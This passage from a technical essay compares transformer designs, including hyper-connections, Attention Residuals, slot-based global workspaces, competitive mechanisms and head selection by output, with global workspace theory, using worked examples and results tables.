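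Hyper-connections, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed at ByteDance, keep the running sum but give each token several residual streams in place of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of released models that use a later version, writes the update as

new streams = B × streams + C × layer(A × streams)

A sets how much the layer reads from each stream, C sets how much of its output goes to each, and B mixes the streams with one another.

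Unrestricted mixing can make training unstable, because the effects of B multiply from layer to layer. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore required B to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic (*Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, 2026). The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the constraint holds however many layers the network has.

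Because each row adds up to one, the old streams compete for a share of each new stream, but because each column also adds up to one, neither can be shut out overall. Suppose two streams hold the numbers 10 and 2. If the new first stream takes 0.9 of the old first and 0.1 of the old second, it holds 9.2, and the new second stream holds 2.8. Raising the old second stream's share of the new first stream to 0.4 lowers the old first's share to 0.6, and the new streams then hold 6.8 and 5.2. The total is 12 both times, because whatever share an old stream loses in one new stream it gains in the other.

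The mixing may not be needed. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites earlier work in which models kept most of their quality without it, using only several streams with learned reading and writing. In the largest of the Kimi Team's small models, a version of constrained hyper-connections had a loss of 1.694, compared with 1.693 for Attention Residuals with blocks and 1.719 for the ordinary sum. So constrained hyper-connections, in which finished outputs don't compete, did almost exactly as well as Attention Residuals, in which they do.

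### The five questions

| Question | Gated heads | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| What are the rivals? | None, since each head has its own gate | Outputs of earlier sublayers or blocks |
| Does one's gain reduce another's share? | No | Yes |
| Is the choice made on finished outputs? | The gate scales a finished output but doesn't use it to decide | Yes, each output helps to set its own score |
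| Is the loser kept out? | There is no loser, though a gate can close almost completely | No, only made smaller, and only for one sublayer |
| Does the choice depend on what the workspace holds? | Yes, through the normalised stream | Yes, through the outputs, but each sublayer's pseudo-query is fixed |

The third answer for gated heads matters in the earlier example of a head that detects negations. With gates, the head does run at "press", and it finds "not". But the gate's score is computed from the same stream the router would have read, before the head produces its result, so the gate may stay nearly closed even when that result is important. An important result can't open the gate, whereas in Baars's account a strong signal can force its way into the workspace. Attention Residuals could partly make up for this, because a later sublayer scores what the attention step actually wrote, but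 only if enough of the head's result got past the gate.

The fixed pseudo-query limits the fifth answer for Attention Residuals, because each sublayer uses the same query for every input and only the results vary. In the dinner-party example for GWT-4, by contrast, the person's conclusions so far determine what they look for next. The variant whose query depends on the input comes closer to this and had the lowest loss in the table. The Kimi Team left it out of their main design because it needs an extra matrix in every sublayer and slows down text generation.

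## Networks built with a shared workspace

Attention Residuals make finished outputs compete, but each sublayer selects among them separately, from a store that keeps everything. Several research groups have followed global workspace theory more closely by building networks around one small store that all components can read but must compete to write to.

### Writing to a few slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, started from ordinary attention, in which every component can read from every other. They replaced this pairwise exchange with a workspace made of a few memory slots, each holding one vector. At every layer of a transformer, or every time step of a recurrent network, the exchange works like this:

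1. Each specialist has a state, a vector that contains the result of its processing so far.
2. Each slot computes a query from its present contents, and each specialist computes a key and a value from its state.
3. A softmax turns the matches between a slot's query and the specialists' keys into weights. In a stricter version, only the *k* specialists with the highest scores can write.
4. The slot takes in the weighted values and keeps part of its old contents.
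5. Every specialist reads a weighted mixture of the slots and adds it to its own state.

In symbols, the writing step is

weights = softmax((M × W_q)(R × W_e)ᵀ ÷ √d)

new contents = weights × (R × W_v)

M has one row for each slot, R has one row for each specialist, and the three W matrices are learned. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. The reading step is

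new state = old state + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where v₁ is the value that the first slot offers and s₁ is the share that this specialist gives it.

Goyal and colleagues use driving as an example. Suppose a slot's query gives a score of 2 to a specialist that tracks road markings, 1 to one that detects unusual sounds and 0 to one that tunes the radio. If only the top two can write, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the radio specialist writes nothing. If the radio specialist's score rises to 1.5, it displaces the sound specialist, whose score hasn't changed.

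The slots carry their contents from layer to layer, and learned gates control how much of the old contents survives each write. A slot's current contents therefore affect which new inputs match its query and how much of the old contents those inputs can replace. This gives earlier content some of the advantage that the first target has in the attentional blink. To test whether this persistence mattered, the researchers emptied the workspace at every layer in a model that answered questions about coloured shapes, and the model learned much more slowly.

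The broadcast matches the one in global workspace theory less closely. Each specialist reads the slots with its own query, so two specialists can receive very different mixtures of the same workspace's contents.

### How many slots?

The gains from the workspace vary a lot between tasks. In the CATER video task, a model has to predict where an object ends up after other objects may have covered it. An ordinary transformer was right 70.8 per cent of the time. With a workspace, accuracy was 71.3 per cent under softmax competition and 71.1 per cent when only five positions could write to it. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The workspace also had eight slots for a sequence of only ten inputs, so it was hardly a bottleneck.

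The workspace was much tighter when the task was to recognise equilateral triangles. The model divided each image into 256 patches, which shared eight slots. The workspace model learned faster than an ordinary transformer and became more accurate. It also needed fewer comparisons. Comparing every patch with every other takes 256 × 256 = 65,536, whereas writing to eight slots and reading from them takes 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096.

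Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a network that predicts how bouncing balls will move. The separation score measures how well the network's internal representation distinguishes the balls, and a perfect score is 1.

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
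| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Phua's agent had its number of slots reduced only after training. These networks had their slots set from the start of training, so the table is a closer test of whether a network learns worse when its workspace is too large. Networks with ten slots learned worse than those with five or eight, which supports Butlin and colleagues' view that a limit encourages useful representations. But this is one task, and the steep drop between eight and ten slots could have a cause specific to that task. Testing larger workspaces on other tasks would show whether the pattern is general.

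A language experiment tested exclusion more directly. In a network with four modules and two slots, the researchers compared a softmax over all four modules with a rule that let only two write. The stricter rule gave the lowest perplexity, and both versions did better than modules that exchanged information in pairs. On CATER, however, the stricter rule had no clear advantage over softmax.

### Tokens or specialists?

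Butlin and colleagues object that the "modules" in this work were tokens or parts of images, not specialists. The objection fits the transformer experiments, in which Goyal and colleagues themselves treat each position as a specialist. The same weights process every patch of an image, so patches with different content still have the same function.

Other experiments in the same paper used modules with their own weights. In one, a network drew images of four handwritten digits side by side, pixel by pixel. With pairwise communication, one of its four modules was active for every pixel. With a workspace, there was a modest division of labour, in which one module handled the digits near the centre of each column and two others handled different parts of the background.

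However, these modules also compete before they write. In the recurrent version, only the modules that respond most strongly to the input update their states. The others keep their old states and produce nothing new, much like heads that a router leaves out. The winners' results then compete for the slots with what the slots already hold. So the modular networks have the real specialists that the transformers lack, but unlike the transformers, which select among finished results, they exclude most of the losers before those modules produce a new result.

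### Competition between mechanisms

The modules in the digit experiment came from *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (Lamb, He and colleagues, 2021). This design cuts the vector at each position into slices and gives each slice its own attention heads and feed-forward block, which together form a "mechanism". Mechanisms stay separate through the whole layer, apart from a small attention step that lets them exchange information, whereas the output matrix mixes the results of ordinary heads as soon as they have attended.

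Each mechanism computes one score from its current state, and a softmax across the mechanisms turns the scores into weights:

new state = normalised(old state + weight × attention result)

As with a gate, every mechanism computes its attention result, but the score doesn't depend on that result. The mechanisms also don't compete for shared space, because each updates only its own slice.

Lamb and colleagues trained versions of their network with and without the competition, so their results help separate the effect of competition from the effect of dividing up the network. For the language tests, they used BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words.

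| Test | Ordinary transformer | Mechanisms without competition | Mechanisms with competition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing words, loss (lower is better) | 2.040 | 2.033 | 2.027 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 89.3 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Removing noise from speech | 2.727 | 2.754 | 2.742 |
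| The same, on a different set of recordings | 2.517 | 2.503 | 2.540 |

Competition improved results on four of these tests and worsened them on two, mostly by small amounts. The researchers expected specialised mechanisms to be less affected by changes in irrelevant parts of the input. The advantage on unfamiliar recordings fits that expectation, but one pair of results is weak evidence for it.

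The competition made the mechanisms specialize. When each training image had a handwritten digit on the left and a photograph on the right, one mechanism became active only on the left and the other only on the right. In the speech model, one handled speech and the other the rest of the recording.

In BERT, a full stop activated the mechanisms differently at the end of a sentence than inside a number or a web address. The mechanisms a token activates can therefore depend on its context. Evidence of this kind was missing for routed heads.

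### A workspace that stops changing

*Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) returned to competition between tokens, in a network that classifies images. Its memory slots hold learned patterns, called priors, which supply the queries. Only the tokens with the highest attention scores can update the slots. With its largest memory, of 128 slots, the network selected 512 tokens from a pool of about 32,800. The pool came from many images, so a patch from one image could displace a patch from another.

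Each update keeps 90 per cent of a slot's old contents and adds 10 per cent of the new. The network broadcasts the result by moving each token towards the stored patterns it most resembles.

Sun and colleagues also added a penalty to stop the slots from all selecting the same tokens. For each token, it measures the total attention received and the number of slots that selected it. The penalty is the variance of each measure divided by the square of its mean, summed over the two measures. Suppose four slots all select the same two of four tokens, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The attention totals are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which contribute 1.5. The counts are 4, 4, 0 and 0, which contribute 1, so the penalty is 2.5. If the slots spread their attention evenly, the penalty is zero. Like load balancing in a router, it discourages selection from concentrating on a few candidates, even when those are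 the best ones.

A six-layer network of this kind outperformed an ordinary twelve-layer image transformer, and the design also beat Goyal and colleagues' on the questions about coloured shapes. But Sun and colleagues freeze the memory after training. Tokens from a new image can then retrieve patterns from the slots but can't change them, so they no longer compete for entry. The slots work more like long-term knowledge than like a workspace that holds whatever matters at the moment.

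### A router that follows a timetable

In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) used clearly specialized modules. One reads a digit, one adds 1 to whatever the workspace holds, and one gives the answer. To add 3 to 4, the network should read the 4 into the workspace, use the adding module three times and then send the 7 to the output.

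A router gives each module a gate, and a softmax makes the gates compete. The workspace then holds the weighted sum of the modules' outputs. After training, the router opened the gates in the right order. The network's accuracy was 100 per cent on digits given as simple codes and 90 per cent on images of handwritten digits.

The researchers also tested the network on numbers left out of training. It did better than a transformer and a standard recurrent network in every condition except one, in which the models trained on adding 1 to 7 and had to add 8. The workspace model had learned a procedure that it could repeat more times, while the other two seemed to have memorised answers.

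The system uses one module after another, much like the dinner-party planning that Butlin and colleagues use to illustrate GWT-4. But the router's only input is the number of times to add 1, so it would open the same gates at the same times whatever the digit or the contents of the workspace. A literal reading of GWT-2 would allow this fixed timetable. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest letting the router respond to the contents of the workspace and the modules, which would bring the network much closer to Baars's account.

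### A workspace inside a trained language model

The networks above acquired their workspace before or during training. In 2026, Fountas and colleagues added one to language models that others had already trained. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, their Global Key-Value Workspace draws on the key-value cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. The method selects components of the cache, writes them to the workspace and broadcasts the result back to all components.

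The models became better at reasoning. Selecting fewer components took less computation and kept much of the benefit of broadcasting everything. As with most routed heads, the limit seems to have saved computation without improving the results. The model selects from keys and values it has already computed, so a component can do its work and still not be selected. This matches global workspace theory better than routing does, although a component of a cache isn't obviously a specialist.

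### Does the broadcast do anything?

A network can contain a competition for a workspace and still make no use of the winner. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a test for this and a small language model to try it on. The model has four modules. One stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and the other two have no memory and only compete. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message, called a packet. A softmax weights the packets, and all the modules receive the same weighted mixture.

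The softmax also includes an empty option that can receive most of the weight, so all the modules can lose at once. If all four packets score 0 and the empty option scores 3, the empty option gets 83 per cent of the weight and each packet gets about 4 per cent.

Suppose the model has read that Jeff holds the football, Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. It should answer "room" when asked where the football is. The researchers replaced the first module's packet with one from another text, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module does not use the packet, the answer stays "room". If the packet contains the final answer and the second module just passes it on, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the second module gets from the packet that Bill has the football and retrieves Bill's location from its own memory, the answer becomes "hospital".

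The model gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, so its modules combine the broadcast with what they know. This did not require competition. When He and Wu fixed every weight at one fifth, so that no packet could gain at another's expense, the modules used the broadcast in the same way. Four modules may be too few for crowding to matter, and a larger set might need selection to keep the mixture readable.

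They also built two models with a similar competitive broadcast but with one module that could read every fact. These models answered all their test questions correctly. When the researchers cut off the broadcast, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, because the module with all the facts could answer without the others. An engineer who added a contest to a transformer would have to check whether it too could answer without the broadcast, since the residual stream provides many routes by which information can bypass a workspace.

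### The designs compared

Every design in the table uses a softmax across the rivals, a fixed number of places, or both, so one rival's gain can reduce another's share. The designs differ on the other questions.

| Design | Rivals | Is the choice made on finished results? | Is the loser kept out? | Does the choice depend on what the workspace holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, transformers | Positions | Yes | Only in the strict version | Yes, the slots supply the queries |
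| Goyal and colleagues, separate modules | Modules | Partly, after an earlier selection | Yes, if it loses the earlier selection | Yes, partly through earlier broadcasts |
| Lamb and colleagues | Mechanisms | No | No, only made smaller | There is no shared workspace |
| Sun and colleagues | Tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only during training |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | Modules | No | No, only made smaller | No |
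| He and Wu | Modules and an empty option | The weights apply to finished packets | No, only made smaller | The packets do, since modules read the broadcast first |

Later work answers the objection about specialists, but only in small networks. The modules in He and Wu's model have separate knowledge and send finished messages, but the model has only 6.9 million parameters, and the researchers decided what each module could read.

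### Selecting heads by their outputs

The same kind of contest could be built into a layer of attention heads. All the heads would attend as usual, and the layer would choose among their results:

1. It computes a query from the normalised residual stream and a key from each head's result.
2. It scores each head by how well its key matches the query. An empty option has a score of its own.
3. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring heads, leaving out any that score below the empty option.
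4. A softmax over the remaining heads and the empty option sets the weights, and the layer adds only those heads' weighted writes to the stream.

In the earlier example of a stream with two numbers, head A writes (2, 4) and head B writes (3, −1). A simplified competition uses each write as its own key, omits the empty option and allows one winner. If the query is (1, 1), A scores 6 and B scores 2, so the layer adds (2, 4) instead of the usual sum, (5, 3). If B finds something else in the text and writes (3, 5), it scores 8 and wins, although A's write hasn't changed. If a different stream produces the query (1, −1), the original writes score −2 and 4, so B wins.

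In this contest, heads would compete after computing their results. The contest would exclude the losers, and its outcome would depend on the state of the stream. It would also help the head that detects negations, because the layer could learn during training to give that head's result a high score when it finds "not".

The main drawback is that the network computes the losing heads' outputs but doesn't use them. Judging by Jin and colleagues' speed test, the attention step would take about 60 per cent longer than with a router that runs half the heads, and scoring would add more time.

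Scoring the heads would take little computation. With a key of 64 numbers for each of the 32 heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, computing the keys, the query and the scores would take about 530,000 multiplications per position, compared with 16.8 million for the layer's output matrix. If only eight heads won, the layer could skip three quarters of that matrix, but different positions would need different parts of it, which could cancel much of the saving.

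As a compromise, a router could pick 16 heads to run, and the layer could then choose eight of their results. This would restore some of the time savings, but the router could again exclude the negation head before that head had processed any input.

As with a router, training would not directly measure whether a losing head would have helped. But the losing heads have already run, so the layer could let in a small share of their writes during training and learn from the effect.

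Scoring each head separately also ignores whether the heads' outputs duplicate or complement each other. Two heads that both write "John" could take two of the eight places, while one of the three units that Llama needs to identify 36 is left out. The layer can't score every possible group, since there are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight heads from 32. It could choose the heads one at a time, adding each head's output to the stream and computing a new query before the next choice. A second head that writes "John" should then score lower, but the layer would need eight successive rounds of scoring instead of the single round a router needs.
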